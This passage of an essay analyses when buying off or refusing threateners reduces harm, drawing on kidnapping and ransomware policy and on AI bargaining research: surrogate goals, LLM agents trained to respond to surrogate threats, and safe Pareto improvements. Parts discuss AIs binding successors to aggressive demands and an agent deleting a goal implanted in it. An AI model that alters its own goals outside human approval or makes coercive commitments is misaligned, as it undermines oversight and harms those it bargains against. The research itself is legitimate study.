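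| Strategic threatener | The harm stops for now. The buyer bears the cost and can expect more threats. | Most such people never make a threat. If one has already bound himself to act, the victims bear the cost. |

Refusing works well in one of these four cases, and a buyer who can't tell the sellers apart has to choose a single policy for both. Suppose, as before, that each seller would do 100 units of harm and wants 20 to stop. Ten are sincere. Another *N* are strategic threateners, who would all come forward if the buyer were known to pay. If the buyer refuses, a share *e* of these *N* carry out their threats anyway, because they don't believe the policy or have already committed themselves. Refusing is then the better policy when

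20(10 + *N*) > 1,000 + 100*eN*.

If refusal deters every strategic threatener, *e* is zero and *N* has to exceed 40, as with the impostors earlier. If one in ten carries out the threat anyway, *N* has to exceed 80. If one in five does, refusing is never better, however many threateners there are, because the average harm from each strategic threatener is as large as the ransom. A lower ransom makes refusal harder to justify. At a ransom of 5, more than 95% of the strategic threateners would have to give up before refusing could be better.

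Kidnapping and ransomware offer some evidence of how many threateners a refusal really deters.

### Kidnapping

The best-known no-concessions policy began almost by accident, when President Nixon's answer about one demand became the general rule, according to the terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins (2018) in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* In March 1973 the Palestinian group Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of the man who had shot Robert Kennedy. A reporter asked Nixon about giving in to blackmail, and he said "we cannot do so and we will not do so". Hours later the terrorists killed two Americans and a Belgian.

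*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) provides the strongest evidence that paying encourages kidnappers. It compares three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, which say they never pay; the European Union without Britain; and ten countries with a reputation for paying, such as France, Germany and Italy. Its model treats kidnappings as random events whose average rate can shift at certain dates, and estimates how much the rate rises after kidnappers win concessions. Between 2001 and 2013, concessions led to 64–87% more kidnappings, depending on the group. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26–57%.

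These estimates are less independent than they look, because eight of the ten paying countries are also in the European group. The countries' behaviour also differed less than their reputations. Between 2001 and 2013, kidnappers won concessions in 10.7% of the American cases and 23.8% of the cases from the ten paying countries. Before 2001, the American figure was 23.1%, slightly higher than that of the paying countries. This was probably because other governments made concessions to free Americans and the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon. A more basic problem is that a terrorist group that is growing stronger may win more concessions and kidnap more people, even if neither causes the other.

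Jenkins doubts that the American policy deters anyone. A database of terrorist incidents lists 356 kidnapped Americans between 1970 and 2016, compared with 149 Britons, 143 French and 108 Germans, so the two countries that refuse to pay head the list. The American total was 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s and at least 118 in the 1990s, so the policy announced in 1973 doesn't appear to have had much effect. But with an average of about eight cases a year, even a large effect would be hard to see. The counts also aren't adjusted for the number of Americans who live and travel in dangerous places, and nobody knows how many more kidnappings there would have been if the United States had paid.

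Jenkins gives several reasons why kidnappers might ignore the policy. Some have never heard of it. Others don't believe it, with good reason after the arms sales to Iran. Many don't care, because they expect someone else to pay. The American government refuses to pay ransoms itself but has never stopped families and companies from paying. In Argentina in the 1970s, the government's hard line led guerrillas to kidnap company executives instead, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

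Governments that gave in fared no better. Brazil freed 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, 40 for the German ambassador the next June, and 70 for the Swiss ambassador after that. Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it. Both claims could easily be true. Everyone can see a government hand over 15 prisoners, but a promise never to do so is unproven until someone tests it.

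### Who pays for the policy

Other researchers agree with Jenkins about who gets kidnapped. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* found no clear link between a country's policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. Since 2001, kidnappers had taken 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 Britons. Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton of the West Point military academy, whose work Jenkins summarises, concluded that jihadist groups mostly seize whoever they happen to come across.

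This may explain much of the apparent conflict with Brandt and colleagues. If kidnappers take any foreigner they can find, a ransom paid by France makes kidnapping more attractive and raises the risk for all foreigners, including Americans. Comparing nationalities would then show no effect, even if ransoms had caused hundreds of kidnappings. A country that refuses alone would also get only a small part of the benefit, because its refusal does little to reduce what kidnappers expect to earn from taking foreigners.

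When a government refuses to pay ransoms, as the American and British governments do, its own hostages are more likely to be killed. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of those from other Western countries. They killed 32% of their British hostages. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* reports that eight in ten hostages from the European Union got out alive, compared with one in four Americans and one in three Britons.

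By a rough calculation, refusing to pay would save hostages' lives overall only if paying almost quadrupled the number of kidnappings. Suppose there are 100 kidnappings under a policy of refusal, and 47% end in death. Suppose also that paying leads to 87% more kidnappings, the highest estimate by Brandt and colleagues, and that 12% of them end in death. Then 47 hostages die under refusal and about 22 under payment.

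The difference in death rates overstates the case for paying. Jenkins points out that jihadists had other reasons to kill Americans, whose armed forces were fighting them, so refusal accounts for only part of it. Hostages who survive may still spend years in captivity, and kidnappers can spend a ransom on weapons that kill other people. How much that last point matters depends on the group. Ransoms were a principal source of money for al-Qaeda's branches in North Africa and Yemen, but New America puts them at no more than 4% of the income of the Islamic State (ISIS) in 2014.

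### Kidnappers who want to kill

Most of these kidnappers wanted money, the release of prisoners or attention, and they usually lost something they could have sold when they killed a hostage, so the evidence is mainly about strategic threateners. ISIS came closer to wanting the harm itself. It publicised beheadings to prove its authenticity and frighten its enemies, and Jenkins says that some terrorists make demands they know a government will reject so that they can kill the hostages and blame the government. A policy of refusing gives such people the answer they want. But they still killed to gain recruits and publicity, while a sadist could want to kill without an audience.

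Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers and breaking up their gangs is the most effective way to reduce kidnapping. American families routinely pay ransoms in ordinary criminal cases at home, yet such kidnappings are uncommon because the police usually catch the culprits. This suggests that punishment can reduce kidnapping where refusing to pay doesn't. But Brandt and colleagues found that casualties among terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings, which they attribute to the dominance of religious fundamentalists. A fanatic who is willing to die may ignore both a refusal and a counterthreat, but imprisoning him still prevents him from kidnapping anyone.

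### Banning ransomware payments

Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to return them or keep them private. The newest proposals on ransomware would make it illegal for some victims to pay, which the American policy on hostages does not do.

Britain's plan is the most ambitious of these. On 3 December 2026 the government said it would ban payments by public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), the ban should make criminals less likely to attempt attacks that can't earn them anything. It needs a new law, the National Security Bill, so it has had no measurable effect yet.

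Other medium and large organisations could still pay but would have to report attacks within 72 hours. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) points out that the announcement leaves out an earlier proposal to require these victims to tell officials before paying, which would have let the government block some payments. The government also won't publish a full list of the infrastructure companies that the ban covers. Attackers will know that a hospital can't pay, but they may have to guess about a private company. A company covered by the ban would then be in the same position as Bob when he bound himself to refusing and Alice couldn't see it.

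A ban that covers only some victims could also push criminals towards businesses that can still pay. The Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025) judged this risk low because most attacks are opportunistic. But criminals who don't choose their victims carefully won't avoid hospitals that are banned from paying, and those who do may attack shops instead. Jamie MacColl, in RUSI's *Businesses banned from paying hackers' ransoms to target cybercrime* (2025), expects most criminals to ignore a limited ban and thinks it would probably take a complete one to make them notice. The Home Office found little support for a complete ban among businesses, which wanted to be able to pay as a last resort.

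Some American states have for several years banned public bodies from paying ransoms. StateScoop reports that North Carolina's ban covers the whole public sector, including schools and the state university, while Florida's leaves out educational institutions. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2024), Tennessee also restricts payments by public bodies, and North Carolina forbids even communicating with the attackers. American law generally leaves private companies free to pay. A North Carolina official says in The Record that the state believes its law discourages attacks on public bodies, but this describes the law's purpose and doesn't measure its effect.

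### Fewer payments, more attacks

Victims around the world have voluntarily been paying less. Ransomware payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to $813 million in 2024, according to estimates by the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, reported in the National Law Review. Only 30% of the victims who negotiated ended up paying. Yet 2024 was a record year for attacks. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) reports that attacks rose by nearly another 50% in 2025, while total payouts fell and the average payout grew.

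So far, attacks have increased as more victims have refused to pay. Refusing may still help, since attacks might have risen even faster if everyone had paid. But we would expect this pattern if attacks are very cheap. Suppose an attack costs a gang $2,000 and a successful one brings in $200,000. The gang makes a profit as long as more than 1% of its victims pay. If the share who pay falls from 60% to 30%, the gang loses half its income but still profits from attacking, and may attack more often to make up the loss. Nearly all victims would have to refuse before attacks stopped being profitable, and even then the gang could sell the stolen data.

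Britain may never find out whether its own ban on ransom payments works. The Home Office admits that it may be unable to measure a fall in payments, because many victims don't report attacks and there is no reliable baseline. Even with no change in the law, ransomware reports to Britain's data-protection regulator rose from 173 in the first quarter of 2023 to 511 in the second, then fell to 211 in the third. Arrests and seizures may have a clearer effect. After police disrupted the LockBit gang in 2024, many of the criminals who had rented its software earned nothing from it.

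As with kidnapping, the people who refuse to pay are often not the people who suffer. In 2024, after ransomware hit Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, two hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. A ban on paying would take the decision away from managers and ministers, who might be tempted to pay to end the disruption quickly, but patients would still have to wait for treatment.

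We can learn even less from ransomware than from kidnapping about people who want the harm for its own sake, because most of the gangs that attack Britain are after money. But Juliette Hudson of the security company CybaVerse points out in SecurityWeek that some states attack infrastructure to gather intelligence or damage a society, and that banning payments will do nothing to stop them.

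## Terms of sale that reward threats less

A buyer can pay some sellers, refuse others, and attach conditions to each deal. Paying everyone attracts impostors, but if the buyer refuses everyone, the victims of a sadist who wants the harm for its own sake get no help. Each condition discourages certain kinds of threat, and people will look for ways around all of them.

### A cut-off date

The buyer could choose a cutoff date from before anyone knew an offer was coming, and pay only for resources the seller owned and cruel aims the seller had on record by that date. Someone who later takes up cruelty, builds a sadistic AI agent or captures more prisoners would get nothing for it. Britain's compensation of slave owners worked somewhat like this, because most of the colonial slave registers were older than the promise of money.

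In the earlier example, ten sadists would each do 100 units of harm, each would stop for 20, and anyone else could imitate them at a cost of 5. The table shows how a cut-off date changes the count.

| Terms | People paid | Cost | Harm prevented | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can apply, and 40 impostors do | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Cut-off date, with all ten sadists on record | 10 | 200 | 1,000 | 800 |
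| Cut-off date, with six of the ten on record | 6 | 120 | 600 | 480 |
| Cut-off date, with six sadists on record and 12 people who had only boasted of cruelty | 18 | 360 | 600 | 240 |
| Cut-off date that leaked early, so that all ten sadists and 40 impostors are on record | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

With a well-kept date, an impostor who starts today can't collect, and forging an old record makes sense only if it costs less than 20. The price of this protection is that the buyer also turns away sadists who kept their wishes to themselves. If a share *q* of the real sadists is on record and no impostor is, the date is better than an open offer once the open offer would attract more than

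40(1 − *q*)

impostors. With six of the ten on record, that is 16.

Counting only criminal convictions as a record would miss many people who had never had the chance to hurt anyone, while counting survey answers, like the earlier ones about creating a hell, would include far too many people.

An early cutoff date protects better against leaks, but it excludes everyone who has sincerely become cruel since then. People have also discussed moral trade in print for more than a decade, so a far-sighted impostor could already be preparing.

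The hardest part is keeping to the date. Suppose ten new sadists appear after the sale, all of them sincere. Everyone can see that a second round would gain the buyer another 800. If people expect one, they have reason to get themselves on record now, and the date no longer offers protection. But if the buyer refuses a second round, the scheme does nothing for the newcomers' victims.

### Excluding people who threaten

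A sadist who is already on record might demand 60 instead of 20, and start hurting prisoners to rush the buyer. To discourage this, the buyer could announce that anyone who makes a threat loses their place on the list.

Excluding sellers who make threats deters them only if they gain from an ordinary sale. Suppose cruelty is worth 20 to the sadist, the buyer normally pays 30, and a successful threat would bring in 60. If the threat fails and the buyer excludes him, he can still be cruel, which is worth 20 to him. Threatening is therefore his better option if he thinks it has more than a 25% chance of working. If the buyer normally paid 20, any chance of success would be enough, and at 40 the chance would have to be above 50%. A high price attracts impostors when anyone can apply, but a buyer with a reliable cut-off date can offer one with less risk of this, and exclusion then deters more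 threats.

A strategic threatener who was never on the list loses nothing by being excluded. For him, the rule is the same as a no-concessions policy, and if he has already committed himself to carrying out his threat, his victims suffer as they would under that policy.

The buyer also has to decide what counts as a threat. A sadist who truthfully explains what he will do without a deal may sound just like an extortionist. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), Baumann calls it "quite difficult" to distinguish threats from trade that benefits both sides, and suggests that training AI systems to do so may be a critical problem. The buyer could avoid much of this difficulty by making the first offer, with a fixed price for everyone on the list, and accepting only yes or no as an answer. Any further demand would then count as a threat. But sadists who wanted more than the fixed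 price would go ahead with the harm, and a clever one could get a friend to make the threat for him. Excluding someone for life would leave him no reason to behave, so a long suspension might work better.

### Buying once, then banning

A ban on cruelty after the sale is meant to stop newcomers from demanding payment and past sellers from demanding more. The same law can include both the purchase and the ban, as it did when the British Empire abolished slavery.

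The prospect of a ban also lowers the price. If a sadist whose cruelty is worth 20 to him thinks there is a 60% chance a ban will come anyway, without compensation, he should accept anything above 8. But he then has reason to do as much harm as he can before the ban, so the sale and the ban should take effect together.

A government that could easily enforce a ban would not need to pay anyone. Payment makes sense when the owners of the harmful resources are strong enough to block or resist the law, and money buys their consent. The government then has to enforce the law against everyone else. Sudan's laws against forced labour did little because the government didn't enforce them, and Britain's ban did not apply in Cuba or Brazil. Owners in different galaxies might have no common government at all.

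Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make contracts iron-clad, but doubt that a law against threats would win agreement or last. Both views can be right, because people sign a contract when they expect to gain from it, whereas a ban also has to bind people who expect to lose.

The technology that makes promises binding would also make threats binding. The Center on Long-Term Risk is a research group that works on preventing disastrous conflict between AI systems. Its *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that if AI systems can inspect one another's decision procedures, aggressive commitments become more credible and so more attractive. Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), a researcher at the center, gives an example in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* of two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a disputed resource.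 If each takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before they find out that their demands are incompatible. A promise to back down in that case might not help, because the other side could exploit it by demanding more.

A ban is probably easiest to agree on early. *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that because threats destroy value overall, most people should want to make them harder as long as they don't know whether they will be making threats or receiving them. Suppose a successful threat gains the threatener 10 and costs the victim 30. Someone who has a chance *p* of being the threatener, and otherwise will be the victim, should support a ban if

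10*p* < 30(1 − *p*),

which holds whenever *p* is below 75%. Once people know which side they will be on, the likely threateners will drop out.

For anyone who plans to buy out destructive actors, the doubt about bans seems to matter more than the hope about contracts. Even an unbreakable contract binds only the seller who signs it, not newcomers. But contracts could help build a ban gradually if every seller agreed, as part of the sale, to help enforce it against others.

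### Restricting everything the seller has

A seller who gives up ten units of resources may later earn or inherit ten more. The buyer can therefore ask for a restriction on everything the seller keeps or ever acquires, including the payment. This prevents the seller from replacing what they sold and then charging for it again.

Such a restriction can add little to the price if the seller also likes harmless things. In the ten-unit example, where harmless goods gave the sadist 2.4 points per unit, the lowest price for buying him out was a little over 4 units. Suppose he also has an even chance of inheriting another ten units. He would lose 5 points on average by giving up the right to use those for harm, so the lowest price rises to 6.25 units. The buyer spends about 2 more units and avoids an expected loss of 500. A sadist who wants only harm would refuse, because the restriction would make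 the payment useless to him.

The restriction has to define what it forbids, which risks the loopholes described earlier. It also has to bind whoever holds the resources later, or the seller could evade it by giving them to a cousin who shares his tastes, or to an AI agent that he built before the sale and no longer controls. Lawyers already write restrictions on land that bind later owners, and a buyer would want the same for factories, computers and spacecraft.

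### Inspection and enforcement

All of these terms depend on someone noticing when a seller breaks them. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study promises whose breach an observer can detect from the parties' actions. Courts or the fear of losing a good reputation can enforce such promises. They think this visibility is close to necessary for any outside enforcement. A buyer should therefore base the contract on things inspectors can see, such as where the prisoners are or who runs the factories, and not rely on a promise to stop wanting harm.

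The more the seller can still lose, the less reliable inspection needs to be. Suppose the sadist could secretly use ten units for harm and gain 10 points. A third party holds harmless goods worth 12 points to him and hands them over only if nobody has caught him cheating. He will cheat unless the chance of detection is above 83%, which is 10 divided by 12. If the goods are worth 24 points, a 42% chance is enough. The buyer can therefore make up for weak inspection by paying more and holding the payment until after inspection. The creditors who cancelled Bolivia's debt at the start gave up the option to withhold payment.

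Distance makes all this harder. Light takes about 2.5 million years to reach us from Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, so a buyer here could not respond to events there in time to help. Inspectors with the power to act would have to travel with the seller's first ships. If the victims were minds running on a sealed computer, the inspectors would also need to see what it was doing.

### The platinum sphere

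These safeguards are meant to reduce the number of threats. Surrogate goals are meant to ensure that nobody suffers if a threatener still carries out a threat. A surrogate goal is an extra aim that someone adopts so that threats will target it instead of what that person really cares about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann's 2017 essay named it.

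Baumann's example is a woman who wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so an extortionist could threaten to kill her unless she pays. She changes her desires so that she also cares intensely that no platinum sphere 42.82 centimetres across exists. The extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere unless she pays. She still loses the money if she pays, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere instead of killing her.

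People can't easily rewrite their desires like this, but a buyer could give such an aim to an AI agent that manages their resources. The steps would be as follows.

1. The buyer picks an outcome that hurts nobody, hardly ever happens by itself, and costs a threatener about as much to bring about as the real harm would.
2. The buyer makes the agent care about preventing it as much as it cares about preventing the harm, or very slightly more.
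3. The buyer lets potential threateners verify the change.
4. When a threat against the surrogate goal arrives, the agent pays or refuses exactly as it would have done for a threat of real harm.

Suppose the agent receives a hundred demands for 20 units each, each backed by a threat of 100 units of harm. It pays 80 of them and refuses 20, and the threateners carry out all 20 threats. The agent loses 1,600 units in payments, and the threats cause 2,000 units of harm. If all the threats concern platinum spheres instead, the agent still pays 1,600 units, but there is no harm. Baumann says explicitly that the method doesn't protect a victim's resources or stop an extortionist from growing more powerful.

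Someone who actually wants the harm gains nothing from a sphere, so surrogate goals are no protection against a sadist. They are useful only against strategic threateners. They might also help to tell the two apart, because a person who insists on threatening real victims when a sphere would work slightly better may well want the victims to suffer. (Or he may be posing as a sadist in order to get on the buyer's list.)

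### How the sphere could fail

An agent that already dreads the sphere has a strong reason to hide this, so Baumann suggests announcing the change before making it, or giving an AI the goal from the start. If threateners think the change is a trick, they will keep threatening the real goal, which leaves the victim no worse off than before.

A threatener might also threaten both at once to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests making the agent care about the size of the sphere, so that anyone who wants more pressure can threaten a bigger sphere instead.

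The surrogate should make threats neither more nor less profitable. Extortionists will do better if it makes threats more profitable. If it makes them less profitable, extortionists may punish the victim for adopting it by targeting the original goal. The balance could also shift over time, for example if better mining made platinum cheap.

The agent may want to undo the change. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an agent that dreads spheres has a reason to adopt another meaningless goal in the same way, or to delete the dread. Baumann responds that the agent should be made to care about keeping its new goals, though it isn't clear how best to do that. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky preferred making the agent dread a harmless event that sometimes happens naturally, because the agent would then have a reason to keep trying to prevent it.

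The last difficulty is especially serious for buyers who all want to prevent cruelty. Baumann imagines a family whose members choose unrelated surrogate goals. An extortionist who threatens one member's surrogate pressures only that person, but a threat to kill the member pressures the whole family. Similarly, torturing prisoners distresses everyone who cares about them. If ten buyers each dread a different sphere, the threatener may still prefer to threaten the prisoners, so the buyers would need to agree on one sphere.

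### Teaching the goal to language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) carried out the first experiments on this in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the person an AI agent works for. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spend money on spreading rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of the company's own money. They wanted the model to give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

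Training the model on examples worked best, while simply telling it to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. A three-step procedure did almost as well as training. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then translated any such threat into the equivalent ordinary one, and finally responded to the translated scenario in a new conversation that didn't mention surrogate goals.

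The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by at most about 1–5%, depending on the model. The trained models' behaviour changed by about 9%, which could lead them to waste resources on saving banknotes from being burned in art installations.

These results show that an agent can treat two threats alike, which is only part of what a surrogate goal needs. The models were of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation and could only give in or refuse. No real adversary chose what to threaten, so the experiments could not show whether a threatener would believe the agent had the surrogate goal and threaten that instead. Without instructions against doing so, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, which would make them far too easy to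 extort.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. It can be hard to know whether an agreement is a Pareto improvement when the parties disagree about what would happen without it. For example, if two rivals each expect the other to back down, neither will accept an even split. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for safe Pareto improvements, which are changes that leave everyone at least as well off no matter how the dispute would have gone without them.

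In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each parliament leaves the decision to an expert commission, which will either send the army to claim the desert or use it only to defend the country's existing territory. If both commissions claim the desert, the countries go to war. The parliaments don't know how the commissions will decide, but they can agree to instruct both commissions to send a political leader instead of the army, and to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as a war.

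| What the commissions choose | Result under the old instructions | Result under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both claim the desert | War: −3 each | Two leaders argue: 1 each |
| One claims, the other yields | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Both yield | 1 each | 1 each |

The commissions face the same choice as before, with the same numbers, so they should behave the same way. If there would have been a war, the two leaders argue instead. Each country's instructions must depend on the other giving the same ones, or one country could send its army against the other's unarmed leader.

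A surrogate goal is a special case. The platinum sphere corresponds to the argument between leaders, because the agent treats the sphere as a disaster even though it is harmless.

The desert scheme requires each side to believe that the other's commission really has the new aims. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that nobody can check this when people with a stake in the outcome make the decisions in their own heads. They propose that the parties first promise to carry out a particular action for each combination of moves, then write their moves on paper and reveal them together. Observers can see whether the parties keep that promise, and nobody has to change their aims.

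*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) also lets the parties make payments. In one example, each of two players can dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9, and if both swerve, each gets 3. If only one dares, he gets 5 and the other gets 1. One player could also concede completely, but without an agreement he never would, because he would get 0 and the other player 8. Under the agreement, whenever the papers show that he swerves and the other dares, he concedes and the other pays him 3 of the 8. He ends up with 3 instead of 1, and the other still gets 5. When both papers show "dare", a lottery gives them a 5 in 12 chance of the crash and otherwise makes both swerve, so each gets −2 on average. Every result is at least as good for both players as it would be without the agreement.

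Across several game sizes, with 50,000 randomly generated games of each size, allowing payments made such improvements considerably more common and more valuable. Payments also made it harder to choose among the improvements, because they can shift gains from one side to the other. The parties may then have to bargain over which improvement to adopt, although they needed the method because they could not reach an agreement by bargaining.

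DiGiovanni describes other versions. Two AIs might simulate a war and honour the result without fighting it. Or each could add a fallback to its demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni and two colleagues, develops this approach. Suppose one AI demands half of a disputed resource, while another demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. With the fallback, both keep their demands but agree that if the demands clash, they will fight without the device.

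People may demand more if a failed negotiation becomes less terrible. DiGiovanni therefore expects AIs to accept such an arrangement only if joining it doesn't lead the other side to raise its demands. Surrogate goals may have to come before any other bargaining commitments, because an agent that doesn't fear the sphere could bargain harder without losing anything. DiGiovanni's agenda aims partly to prevent developers from accidentally ruling out this option. For example, a rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval might rule it out if a war had left no one to give that approval.

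The main limitation for a buyer is that these schemes leave a threatener at least as well off as before, so people who profit from threats will keep making them. The victims are safer, but the buyer still loses more than if nobody had made a threat.

### A million owners

So far, one buyer has paid for everything, but everyone who minds cruelty benefits when it stops, including those who paid nothing. Forethought's essay on moral public goods is about such goods, which many people want to exist for moral reasons. In its example, described earlier, each of a million galaxy owners gets a value of 1 from a galaxy full of their own copies, but 1,000 if all of them build civilisations instead. An owner who makes copies while the rest build civilisations gets 1,000.999. Making copies gains an owner 0.999 whatever the others do, so without an enforceable agreement everyone makes copies and gets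 about 1.

Suppose one owner is a sadist who would sell his galaxy for harmless goods that cost 50 galaxies to produce. Each of the others would give up a thousandth of a galaxy to prevent the cruelty. Together they would pay up to about 1,000 galaxies, far more than the 50 needed, and an equal share of the cost would be 0.00005 of a galaxy each. But no single owner would pay anywhere near 50, and each would rather let the others pay.

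A contract could take effect only if enough people sign. If it requires everyone's signature, one eccentric can block it. If it requires 90%, each owner can hope that enough others will sign. An owner's share would then be about 0.000056 of a galaxy, so signing makes sense only if there is at least a one in eighteen chance that a successful contract would have failed without that signature. With a million independent owners, the chance is well below 1% even if everyone expects a close result. Forethought models such contracts and finds that they usually fail in groups of thousands to tens of millions unless the gains are enormous. Paying signers a small sum if the contract fails doesn't help much, because people still hold out, hoping it will succeed without them.

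Advanced technology could make this worse by letting people who expect such a contract edit their own desires so that they no longer mind the torture. The organiser would then leave them out, since they would refuse to pay, and if everyone edited their desires this way there would be no fund. This is the reverse of the seller who makes himself cruel in order to be paid, and Forethought considers a similar remedy. The organiser could commit to including everyone who had ever cared about the good, if people's past values could be verified. People would then have nothing to gain by changing their desires, but they might hurry to do so before the organiser made the commitment.

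Forethought suspects these problems may have no voluntary solution, and currently prefers a government that taxes people and spends the money on shared goods they vote for. Taxation also suits a sale that comes with a ban, because the same legislature can pass the tax and the ban. But a government that could tax a million galaxies might be strong enough to stop the sadist without paying him.

The essay discusses one possible way to avoid free-riding without a government. If the universe contains a huge number of people who reason alike, an owner might treat their own choice to pay or keep their money as evidence that many others will choose the same. This could raise a lot of money, but only from people who accept that way of making decisions and believe that their choices are linked.

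### A fund that buys and refuses as one

A smaller group of buyers could set up a common fund. In an earlier example, each of six buyers gained 80 by paying a sadist but cost the other five a total of 150, so all six ended up worse off. A fund acting for all six would refuse to pay, unless the other five valued the rescue enough to make up the difference. It could also keep one list with one cut-off date, so that a seller couldn't try another member after one refused.

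Members would have to stop making payments of their own. Since a private deal is worth 80 to a member, each could leave a deposit of more than 80 with the fund, which would keep it if the member made such a deal. Even that might not stop a member from paying when the victim is their child.

A fund is also a better target for extortion. The galaxy owners would each give up at most a thousandth of a galaxy and would rather others contributed, so a strategic threatener who demanded 50 galaxies from them would probably get nothing. The free-riding that prevents them from buying out a sadist also protects them from extortion. Once they have a fund that can spend 1,000 galaxies, the threatener can demand the 50 from the fund. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers whether potential victims should split up or join together, but leaves the question open. A threatener would find it hard to collect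 from many separate victims at once, but could easily extort them one at a time unless they punished threateners together.

The essay also considers an auction in which several extortionists make ever larger threats against the same victim. Baumann tentatively thinks this wouldn't work well, because a victim who can't satisfy everyone has more reason to refuse them all. A fund could encourage that conclusion by publishing rules that forbid its managers to pay anyone outside the list. It could also adopt one surrogate goal for all its members, which would solve the problem of the family with unrelated spheres.

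Forethought accepts that cooperation may make a group easier to threaten, but doesn't expect the members to end up worse off overall by their own standards. People who care mainly about preventing suffering could be an exception. They would bear the risk of threats against what they value and benefit less from whatever else the group builds together. They may therefore have the most to fear from a badly run fund, even though they have the strongest reason to want cruelty stopped.
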